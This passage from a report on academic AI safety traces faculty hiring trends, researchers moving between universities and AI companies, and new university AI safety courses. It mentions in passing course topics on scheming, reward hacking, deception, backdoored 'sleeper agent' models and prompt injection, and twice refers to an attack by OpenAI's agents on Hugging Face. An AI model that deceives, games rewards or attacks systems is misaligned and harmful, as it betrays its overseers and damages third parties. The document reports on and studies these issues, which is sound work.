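| 2026 | autumn 2025 | 311 | 588 | 29% | 21% | 171 |

The last column is the number of posts multiplied by AI's share. Wills calculates the shares only from ads that name a field, which covered 72 percent of posts in the 2023 edition. The estimates therefore assume that AI's share was the same among the other posts.

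The 2024 figures come from Wills. The 2026 figures come from *AI and Tech Roles Dominating Faculty Searches in Higher Education*, an article on the job site Academic Jobs that uses the same grouping of fields but doesn't name the study behind its numbers. The article is careless in places, such as in its claim that nearly half of the posts target AI-related fields. It apparently reached that figure by adding security's 21 percent to AI's 29 percent, though many security researchers work on cryptography or networks.

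Wills stopped collecting ads for the 2023 edition about two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so that edition is a clean baseline. The 2024 edition was the first after ChatGPT, and the 2026 edition was the first in which most departments could have planned their posts with reasoning models in mind. AI's share rose by five percentage points between the 2023 and 2024 editions and by eight over the next two years, or four a year, which looks like a steady rise.

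If the 2023 share really was 18 percent, the first gain was only three points and growth sped up a little. The table has no figures for 2025, so we can't tell how the later eight-point gain was split between the two years. A 2025 share of about 25 percent would mean steady growth, while 22 percent would mean that most of the gain came after reasoning models. On the usual schedule, the 2027 edition should appear around the turn of the year. It will be the first to cover ads posted after the attack on Hugging Face.

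AI had a record share of advertised posts in 2026, but departments advertised about a third fewer posts overall than in the 2024 edition. The estimated number of AI posts fell slightly, from 182 to 171. Departments mostly cut posts in other subjects.

Money was one likely reason for the cuts. In March 2025 CRA surveyed computing departments about how uncertainty over federal research funding affected their hiring. CRA's *April CRN 2025* (2025) reported that 90 percent of the departments that replied had launched a search that academic year, and that those with open posts had an average of 3.23 on the tenure track. Departments that answered a later survey had at least 27 percent fewer open faculty posts the following year, so most of the fall since the 2024 edition probably came in the last year.

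Falling enrolment may also have reduced hiring. CRA's *Taulbee Survey 2025* found that new enrolments in computer science fell by 12.9 percent for bachelor's degrees, 10.3 percent for master's degrees and 15 percent for doctorates. Departments had planned most of the posts they advertised in autumn 2025 before they had those figures, so the fall may reduce hiring more in the next round. The drop in new doctoral students also means fewer people who could become professors of AI safety in the 2030s.

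### Posts that name safety

None of this shows how many departments wanted a safety researcher. Wills grouped the topics in the 2023 edition into 16 areas, none of them for safe or trustworthy AI. "AI Ethics/Fairness" was under AI, "Trusted Computing" under security, and "Responsible Computing" under a group of leftover topics. A post in AI alignment would most likely have counted as AI, and one in defending language models could have counted as AI or security.

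Some job ads name AI safety or something close to it. Universities in Georgia, Arizona and Utah have sought people in AI security, trustworthiness and responsible AI. The AI security post is the closest to AI safety in the narrow sense, but it could go to someone who protects agents from prompt injection or to someone who uses machine learning to detect computer viruses, and only the first would be a safety researcher. Trustworthiness usually includes fairness and privacy as well as robustness. A cluster in responsible AI, in which a university fills several posts on one theme, could include a safety researcher, but it could equally consist of a lawyer, a sociologist and a specialist in medical data.

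Job sites also mix the narrow and wide senses of AI safety. AcademicJobsOnline's *Job Listings*, for example, include one post labelled "Security and Trustworthy AI". The text of the ad is a better guide to what the post covers than its label.

Counting these ads would still miss many safety hires, perhaps most, because a department can fill a general machine learning post with someone who works on interpretability.

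Safety papers made up 8.3 percent of papers at ICLR and ICML in 2026. If safety researchers got the same share of the 171 or so AI posts, they would fill about 14. The same rough calculation gives about eight for the 2024 edition, when safety's share of papers was 4.2 percent. Safety hiring could therefore have nearly doubled while AI hiring as a whole shrank slightly. But hiring may not match the share of papers so closely, because committees also need someone to teach introductory machine learning and may prefer candidates whose subject seems more likely to last.

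### Advertised posts that stay empty

Departments don't fill every faculty post they advertise. Wills (2019) surveyed 147 institutions for *Outcomes of Advertised Computer Science Faculty Searches for 2019* and found that only 56 percent had hired at least as many people as they wanted. According to CRA, departments filled 303 of 388 assistant professor posts in 2025, or 78 percent. At that rate, 14 advertised safety posts would lead to about 11 hires.

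Rejected offers were the most common reason that posts went unfilled, cited as the main reason in 46 percent of 98 responses about unfilled posts at all levels. In another 21 percent, the department hadn't found a person who met its goals. Some of the candidates who declined offers probably went to companies, but others will have taken a better offer from another university and so stayed in academia.

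New hires also have to replace people who leave. In 89 departments that reported figures every year, the number of assistant professors fell by 6.6 percent in 2025, to 1,100. The numbers of associate and full professors fell too, which suggests that promotions alone don't explain the drop. All three ranks had never fallen together before in CRA's data, which go back to 2020. The departments still expected to grow again, with about 11.5 percent more assistant professors a year later. That looks optimistic given the drop in advertised posts.

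### Researchers who moved or split their time

Maksym Andriushchenko was hired in 2025 and leads the Tübingen group on agents. He was already in the field, having published on jailbreaks as a doctoral student in Lausanne. His post is at a research institute, so it isn't an ordinary professorship.

Several well-known academics took jobs at AI companies, at least for a time. Samuel Bowman, who started New York University's Alignment Research Group, went to Anthropic in 2022. The same year, Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at UT Austin, took leave to work on safety at OpenAI, returning about two years later. David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto spent a long sabbatical at Anthropic, working on ways to test whether models are aligned, and then went back. Boaz Barak joined OpenAI in 2024 but kept a professorship at Harvard, where he has since taught a course on AI safety.

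All four moves began before OpenAI released o1-preview, so reasoning models didn't start the traffic between universities and companies.

Other professors set up organisations. In 2024, Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley co-founded Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for understanding and testing AI systems. In June 2025, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal launched LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build AI that is safe by design. Both founders kept their ties to their universities, but running an organisation takes time that a professor would otherwise spend on students.

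### Do companies drain academic safety research?

The first argument that universities are losing AI researchers to companies is pay. According to Academic Jobs, companies pay AI researchers twice the academic average. It doesn't identify the reports behind this figure, but few people in the field would be surprised by it.

Computing power may matter more than pay to researchers who have already accepted an academic salary. University groups can study the internals of open models such as DeepSeek-R1, but not those of a leading company's best model. They also can't repeat the training run that produced such a model to find out when a bad behaviour appeared. Researchers who think the most serious risks will come from the strongest models therefore have a reason besides pay to leave academia. If enough professors leave, universities will have fewer people to write papers and supervise students,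 and fewer students will learn the subject.

Across computing as a whole, few faculty departures in 2025 were moves to industry. CRA found that such moves made up 7.5 percent of the losses departments reported, compared with 39 percent for retirements and 38 percent for moves to other academic posts. Departments hired 55 people from industry that year, or 13 percent of new hires at all levels. They probably lost fewer than that to industry. At 7.5 percent of losses, 55 departures to industry would mean that the 109 departments reporting on losses lost an average of nearly seven people each for all reasons, and the median among departments that lost anyone was two.

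That comparison makes universities look better off than they are, though. Fifteen of the 55 became teaching professors, and most of the others took jobs outside the tenure track. An experienced engineer who teaches programming doesn't replace a professor who supervised doctoral students in interpretability. CRA's figures also cover all of computing. AI safety is unusual because companies have large teams working on the same questions as academics, so the share of safety professors who leave for industry could easily be several times 7.5 percent. Professors who go on leave or cut back to half time may not be counted as losses.

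Counts of faculty departures and rejected offers also omit people who leave academia right after their doctorates, such as a new graduate who joins Anthropic without applying for any academic job. Academia may well lose more people this way, since graduates far outnumber professors.

Defenders of joint posts argue that universities also learn from companies. Someone who has worked inside a company knows which safety problems its staff face and which published methods failed when they tried them, and can steer students away from obsolete questions. Company researchers already co-author many safety papers that other people lead.

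This is a good argument for letting professors spend a year or two at a company, and a weaker one for permanent half-time posts. The benefit depends on the professor having time for students and being free to talk about what they learned. A professor paid by OpenAI may have seen the most important evidence about a model's behaviour but be unable to publish it. Some will also hesitate to criticise their employer. Universities are useful to AI safety partly because their researchers can check companies' claims without asking permission, and a department where every safety professor had a company contract would be much less able to do this.

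A professor's move to a company isn't necessarily a loss for AI safety. Bowman could do alignment research at Anthropic that would have been impossible at a university. But such moves leave fewer people to train newcomers and work independently, and the number of papers doesn't measure training or independence.

### What a full count would need

A list of names can show that safety researchers get academic jobs and that professors move to companies and sometimes return, but not how often these things happen. Universities announce new professors but rarely announce that someone has extended their leave. Companies also try hardest to recruit famous researchers, who are easier to trace than new assistant professors at small universities, so a list like this one probably exaggerates departures.

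A full count could take everyone with at least three safety papers in the three-conference dataset and record their employer each September from 2019 to 2026, with separate categories for tenure-track posts, joint posts and leave. Doing the same for a random sample of other machine learning researchers would show whether safety differs from the rest of the field. It would also help to record whether each new safety professor had worked on safety before being hired, because a professor who switches to safety after getting tenure adds to the field without any department having decided to invest in it.

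Even then, a change would be hard to detect quickly. If departments hire about 11 safety professors a year, chance will often move the total by three or four, so a rise from 11 to 15 would be weak evidence of a real change. A doubling would be noticeable, but being confident that it had lasted would take two or three years of figures. Those figures won't exist before 2028, because the first faculty posts that reasoning models could have prompted began only this autumn.

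## New courses on AI safety

New courses should appear in response to reasoning models sooner than new faculty posts, but courses are also much easier to drop. A seminar may not run again if its professor goes on leave or loses interest, whereas a department has to find someone else to teach a required course.

### How Harvard's course began

Boaz Barak first taught CS 2881R in autumn 2025. It was Harvard's first AI safety course, according to its head teaching fellow. Around the start of July, Barak had not yet decided what the course should cover, so he asked readers of the forum LessWrong for ideas in *Call for suggestions* (2025). He wanted about 80 percent of the course to be technical. The first lecture was on 4 September.

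Harvard could move this quickly partly because it listed the course under an existing heading, topics in the foundations of machine learning, much as it had listed Barak's earlier seminar, *CS229br Foundations of Deep Learning*. A professor can change the subject under such a heading from year to year, probably without asking a committee to approve a new course.

In *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), Barak wrote that AI may change the world profoundly within decades, and that forecasts range from utopia to catastrophe. He wanted to teach technical ways to avoid the worst outcomes. The course would emphasise how to measure safety and whether each problem gets better or worse as AI systems grow.

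Reasoning models were probably on Barak's mind, though he didn't give them as a reason for the course. His example of AI surprising even bullish forecasters was its gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which reasoning models achieved. He had also given a guest lecture on o1 at Princeton that March.

Students from Harvard and MIT could apply, and 274 people filled out an interest form. Barak capped enrolment to keep discussion workable and because computing power was limited. Applicants had to replicate a result on emergent misalignment as a "homework zero", and the staff repaid up to $40 of their computing costs. The staff chose students based on their homework, interest and background. The final class had 65 students.

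### What the students did

Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025) lists thirteen weekly lectures. After an introduction, the class studied:

- how companies train language models
- attacks on models, and security
- the written specifications that tell a model how to behave
- content policies
- AI that helps to improve AI
- the relation between capabilities and safety
- scheming, reward hacking and deception
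- economic effects
- interpretability
- emotional reliance on AI, and persuasion
- military uses and surveillance
- possible futures for 2035

Reasoning models came up in at least three of the lectures, but no lecture had reasoning models or agents as its main subject. Two of the five required readings on training were about DeepSeek-R1 and deliberative alignment, a method that teaches a reasoning model safety rules and trains it to think them through before it answers. The experiment planned for the lecture on attacks compared how models respond at different levels of reasoning effort, and the lecture on interpretability included chains of thought.

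Students in Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025) first replicated one of five safety papers, adding a small variation of their own. For the final project, they wrote a five-to-ten-page paper in the style of a NeurIPS submission and presented a poster. One group studied subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's hidden traits from data that seems unrelated. For example, it might pick up a liking for owls from lists of numbers. Nearly every week, volunteers presented a small experiment on the subject of the lecture.

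Barak was pleased with these experiments when he reviewed the course in *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (2025), three weeks after it began. He thought even the failed ones were useful, because researchers rarely hear about each other's failures. Students also commented on the readings online before class, which showed him what they found confusing. He was less happy with his timekeeping, and worried that students learned less from the more philosophical lectures. The course covered so many topics that it couldn't go deeply into any of them.

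In hindsight, the head teaching fellow would have shared the grading rules sooner, given credit for the weekly experiments, and started the final projects earlier, since students had only about a month for them. The fellow thought the course would not have worked as well for undergraduates because it relied on students who cared more about learning than about grades. The course also took a lot of the fellow's time, which may make it hard for other universities to copy. Famous guest speakers seemed less essential.

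### How students rated it

Harvard (2025) received 44 responses to its official evaluation, but not everyone answered every question. The scale runs from 1 to 5.

| Question | Answers | Course average | Department average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course overall | 35 | 4.43 | 3.99 |
| Materials | 34 | 4.41 | 4.13 |
| Assignments | 32 | 4.19 | 3.79 |
| Feedback on students' work | 32 | 3.59 | 3.68 |

The 30 students who didn't rate the course overall would have had to give it an average of about 3.5 to bring the class down to the department's average. That is possible, but only one of the 35 who did rate it gave it less than 3. A bigger problem with the comparison is that the students had competed for their places and were probably keener on the subject than students in an ordinary computer science course. The high score therefore doesn't show that Barak's course was better taught.

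Ten of 32 students found the course easy or very easy, and several wanted more technical lectures or problem sets, so Barak's worry about the philosophical lectures had some basis. Some students also complained that they heard little about how their projects had gone, which fits the low score for feedback.

Whether the course produced researchers matters more for the growth of the field. Eighteen of 32 students said it had affected their plans for study or work quite a bit or very much. Of the 30 who rated how well it pointed them to a possible dissertation topic or research lab, 23 gave it the top mark. These are good signs, but many of the students must have been interested in safety research already, so their work in two or three years will be better evidence.

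### A teacher employed by OpenAI

Barak works part-time on OpenAI's alignment team, and he disclosed this on the course website as a potential conflict of interest. Students who were uncomfortable with this could contact him, the other staff or the school's administration. He added that he would consider it a great success if his students went on to work in AI safety anywhere, including at OpenAI's competitors.

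In his September review, Barak admitted that he found it easier to get speakers from OpenAI and knew its methods best. He tried to invite a range of speakers, but wasn't sure how well he was handling the problem. A reader was surprised, because other safety programmes had attracted speakers from across the field. Barak replied with a list of seven confirmed guests from outside OpenAI.

The course website lists ten guest lecturers. Eight came from AI companies, with four from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and one from Google DeepMind. The other two came from independent safety organisations, one from Redwood Research and one from Apollo Research. None is listed with a university affiliation.

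One student complained that the course "takes current industry work on AI safety as gospel" and left too little time to challenge the speakers. The student also thought that putting nearly every class on YouTube discouraged controversial discussion. Most classmates apparently disagreed, since 27 of 29 felt comfortable expressing their views on controversial topics, and many named the guests as the best part of the course. The complaint about industry work still seems fair, because eight of the ten guests came from companies and even students who felt free to speak may have heard too few outside views.

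Harvard offered the course again in autumn 2026, although another student had doubted that it ever would. Barak (2026) has posted notes from the first six lectures. The guests included the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones, so at least the early lectures drew on a wider range of people. Several of the students who wrote the notes were in their second or third year of college.

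The second lecture, on 10 September, was about cyber capabilities, a subject that had no lecture of its own in 2025. It came two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, though the attack may not have prompted it. An existing course can add a new subject much faster than a university can create a new course.

### Courses at other universities

Princeton's seminar *COS 598A* began on 29 January 2025, four and a half months after o1-preview came out. Its teacher, Peter Henderson, built it around debates. One student presented a paper, two defended it and two criticised it, as conference reviewers would, and the audience scored the paper before and after the debate.

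In a guest lecture at Princeton that took up half a class, Barak argued that a reasoning model becomes harder to attack when it spends more computation on its answer. Another class covered multi-agent systems, though some of the suggested readings were about older kinds of agents.

Elad Hazan had taught an AI safety seminar at Princeton before the 2025 one. According to his *Teaching*, it ran in autumn 2023 and covered AI risks, alignment methods, interpretability and game theory. Two professors have now taught the subject there, which is better evidence of lasting interest than one professor repeating a course.

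*DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI* (2025), at the University of California, San Diego (UCSD), was closer to an ordinary course, with weekly homework and a final quiz. One of its 16 classes was about agents, and part of another covered prompt injection. Three were about watermarking, which hides a signal in AI-generated content so that people can identify the content later. The company Thinking Machines gave students access to Tinker, its service for training models. UCSD said that sponsors had no influence on the course's content or grading.

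The University of Massachusetts Amherst offers two courses for graduate students in computer science. *Computer Science 692PA* (2025) was a one-credit course that met for an hour a week and hosted talks by outside researchers on safety, privacy and security. *Computer Science 690S* (2026) is a three-credit course on AI alignment. It teaches how a machine can learn what people want from their demonstrations and preferences, with applications to robots, self-driving cars and language models. Neither course description mentions reasoning models, and "agent" in the alignment course can mean any system that pursues goals.

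Oxford's five-day course *AI Safety and Alignment* (2025) took about 30 hours to attend in full, compared with 36 hours of classes at Harvard. The lectures were open to all Oxford students, but the lecturer, Fazl Barez, reserved the afternoon labs for students in the AIMS doctoral programme, who also had to write a 1,500-word report to pass. The syllabus included deliberative alignment but had no session on agents. Its case study on "sleeper agents" was about language models with hidden backdoors, so a keyword search could easily misclassify the course as teaching about agents.

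Two courses from 2026 put more emphasis on agents. One of them, *AI Safety* at the University of Tübingen, focuses on large language models and AI agents. One of its three teachers, Maksym Andriushchenko, had moved to Tübingen less than a year earlier, in September 2025.

At the University of Toronto, the mathematician Yevgeny Liokumovich is teaching a graduate course on the mathematics of AI safety. The course spends one week on game theory between agents, and parts of other weeks on training models to reason and on attacks on agents (Fields Institute, *Fields Academy Shared Graduate Course*, 2026). It has 60 places, and students from other universities can join online. Liokumovich recommends lecture notes from courses at Toronto, Cornell and Harvard, which should make it easier for mathematicians without a background in AI safety to teach the subject.

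In the table, the dates are the earliest confirmed terms for each course, so some of the courses may be older.

| Course | Term | Level and credit | Share on reasoning models or agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton COS 598A | Spring 2025 | Advanced seminar, one term | 1.5 of 12 classes |
| Harvard CS 2881R | Autumn 2025 | Graduate, one term | Parts of at least 3 of 13 lectures |
| UC San Diego DSC 291 | Autumn 2025 | Graduate, ten weeks | 1 of 16 classes, and part of another |
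| UMass Amherst 692PA | Autumn 2025 | Graduate, 1 credit | None in the description |
| Oxford | October 2025 | Doctoral module, five days | Part of one day |
| Tübingen | Summer 2026 | Master's, 6 credit points | Agents are one of two main subjects |
| UMass Amherst 690S | Autumn 2026 | Graduate, 3 credits | None in the description |
| Toronto MAT1510 | Autumn 2026 | Graduate, one term | 1 of 10 teaching weeks, and parts of others |

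The three full-term courses in 2025 spent around a tenth of their time on reasoning models or agents. This is only weak evidence that professors started the courses mainly for other reasons, because an introductory course has to cover basics such as how language models work, whatever prompted it.

### The courses that came before

The best evidence on earlier courses comes from Roger Grosse, who taught AI alignment at Toronto in the winter term of 2024. In *About This Course*, he wrote that, as far as he knew, his was the fifth regular course on alignment at a major university. Three of the other four were less than six months old.

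If he was right, there was one such course until about mid-2023, and four more, including his own, started over the next half-year or so. Autumn 2023 was the first autumn term that professors could plan after ChatGPT's release. All of this happened at least seven months before o1-preview came out, so reasoning models can't have caused it.

Grosse's count was one professor's impression and covered only regular courses at major universities. It probably leaves out courses in other departments, such as the one described in *I designed an AI safety course (for a philosophy department)*. That course also ran in autumn 2023, for students who might know nothing about how AI works. But the count would be wrong about the timing only if Grosse had missed several older courses on his own subject.

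As with papers, such a high growth rate would be almost impossible to repeat. Even if growth has slowed a lot, there could be more new courses each year now than in 2023.

No catalogue or survey seems to record when universities first offered AI safety courses. *Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) compares courses at Stanford, Princeton, Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon and elsewhere, but describes its selection as illustrative rather than exhaustive. The university courses it covers usually combined machine learning basics with safety concepts and some practice in testing models. Students led the Berkeley course, and courses in Japan tended to emphasise ethics more.

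Tan and colleagues also taught their own seven-week course to 35 students in Japan in 2024. The course involved no programming. Of the 19 students who answered a survey, 16 were satisfied. One student project became a workshop paper at ICLR 2025.

AI Safety Atlas' *AI Safety Courses* lists only courses that use the Atlas' teaching materials, including ones at the École normale supérieure in Paris and the University of British Columbia, and gives no starting dates. The list therefore can't show how many AI safety courses began each year, or whether that number rose after reasoning models appeared.

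Searching for more courses would not solve this problem, because recent courses, like recent centres, are easier to find. A fairer method would be to choose 50 universities in advance and search their archived catalogues for each year since 2018 with the same terms. Someone would still need to read the course descriptions, since "alignment" and "safety" have other meanings in engineering.

### Required courses and degrees

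Lasting adoption would mean that a course continues after its first teacher leaves, or that students have to take it. The courses at Tübingen and UMass Amherst look more like regular teaching than Harvard's does, because they have a fixed number of credits and the plain titles "AI Safety" and "AI Alignment". Oxford's doctoral students can take safety as a module in their programme. None of these courses seems to be compulsory for a whole degree.

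Universities require courses in AI ethics more often than courses in AI safety. In *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S*, Muzny, Ithier and colleagues (2026) searched the websites of 569 American universities and found 73 undergraduate majors in AI by April 2026, up from 62 at the end of January. More than a third of the 66 majors they could analyse required a course in AI ethics, as did just under a quarter of the 87 AI minors they examined.

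Muzny and colleagues sorted AI courses into 13 types, including one for responsible or ethical AI but none for safety. They would probably have counted a required safety course as ethics or miscellaneous, so their figures could include a few. Even so, safety seems to be required far less often than ethics, although it overtook ethics in Silva and Oduro's count of papers in 2025.

The standard American guidelines for computer science degrees may be part of the reason. Their 2023 edition recommends 12 hours of AI among the 270 hours that every student should take, compared with none in 2013. Those hours include AI's applications and their effects on society, but none of the guidelines' 12 AI topics is specifically about safety. Departments don't have to follow the guidelines, but a professor who wants to make a safety course compulsory can't point to them for support.

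New degrees also have broader names than "AI safety". The University of Leeds planned to start a master's in AI ethics and society in September 2026, and Oxford announced a 12-month degree in law, governance and AI in *A new MSc where you can lead the governance of AI*. The University at Albany opened a minor in the ethics and philosophy of AI in spring 2026 (Bump, 2026, *UAlbany Launches Minor in Ethics and Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence*). Georgetown has an undergraduate certificate in AI, and one of the university's computer scientists hopes to add some AI safety to it.

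Neither reasoning models nor ChatGPT is needed to explain degrees like these, because Cambridge was planning one before either was released. According to Varsity's *University launches UK’s first Master’s degree in responsible use of artificial intelligence*, it planned to admit the first students to its master's in the responsible use of AI in October 2021.

There doesn't seem to be a master's degree in AI safety in the narrow sense yet. The closest is a programme in Valencia, Spain, a 150-hour course for 40 participants on testing AI systems for capabilities and safety. It leads to a diploma worth 15 European credits, a quarter of a normal year of study. The organisers describe it in *AI evaluation programme* as a foundation for "the first MSc in the field".

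It is too early to conclude much from the lack of a full degree. Muzny and colleagues estimate that an American university takes one to two years to approve a new AI degree. A department that started work when o1-preview came out would have got approval between autumn 2025 and autumn 2026, and would then have had to recruit students. Most departments would have waited to see whether reasoning models mattered. A degree prompted by the coding agents of 2025 might not admit students until autumn 2027.
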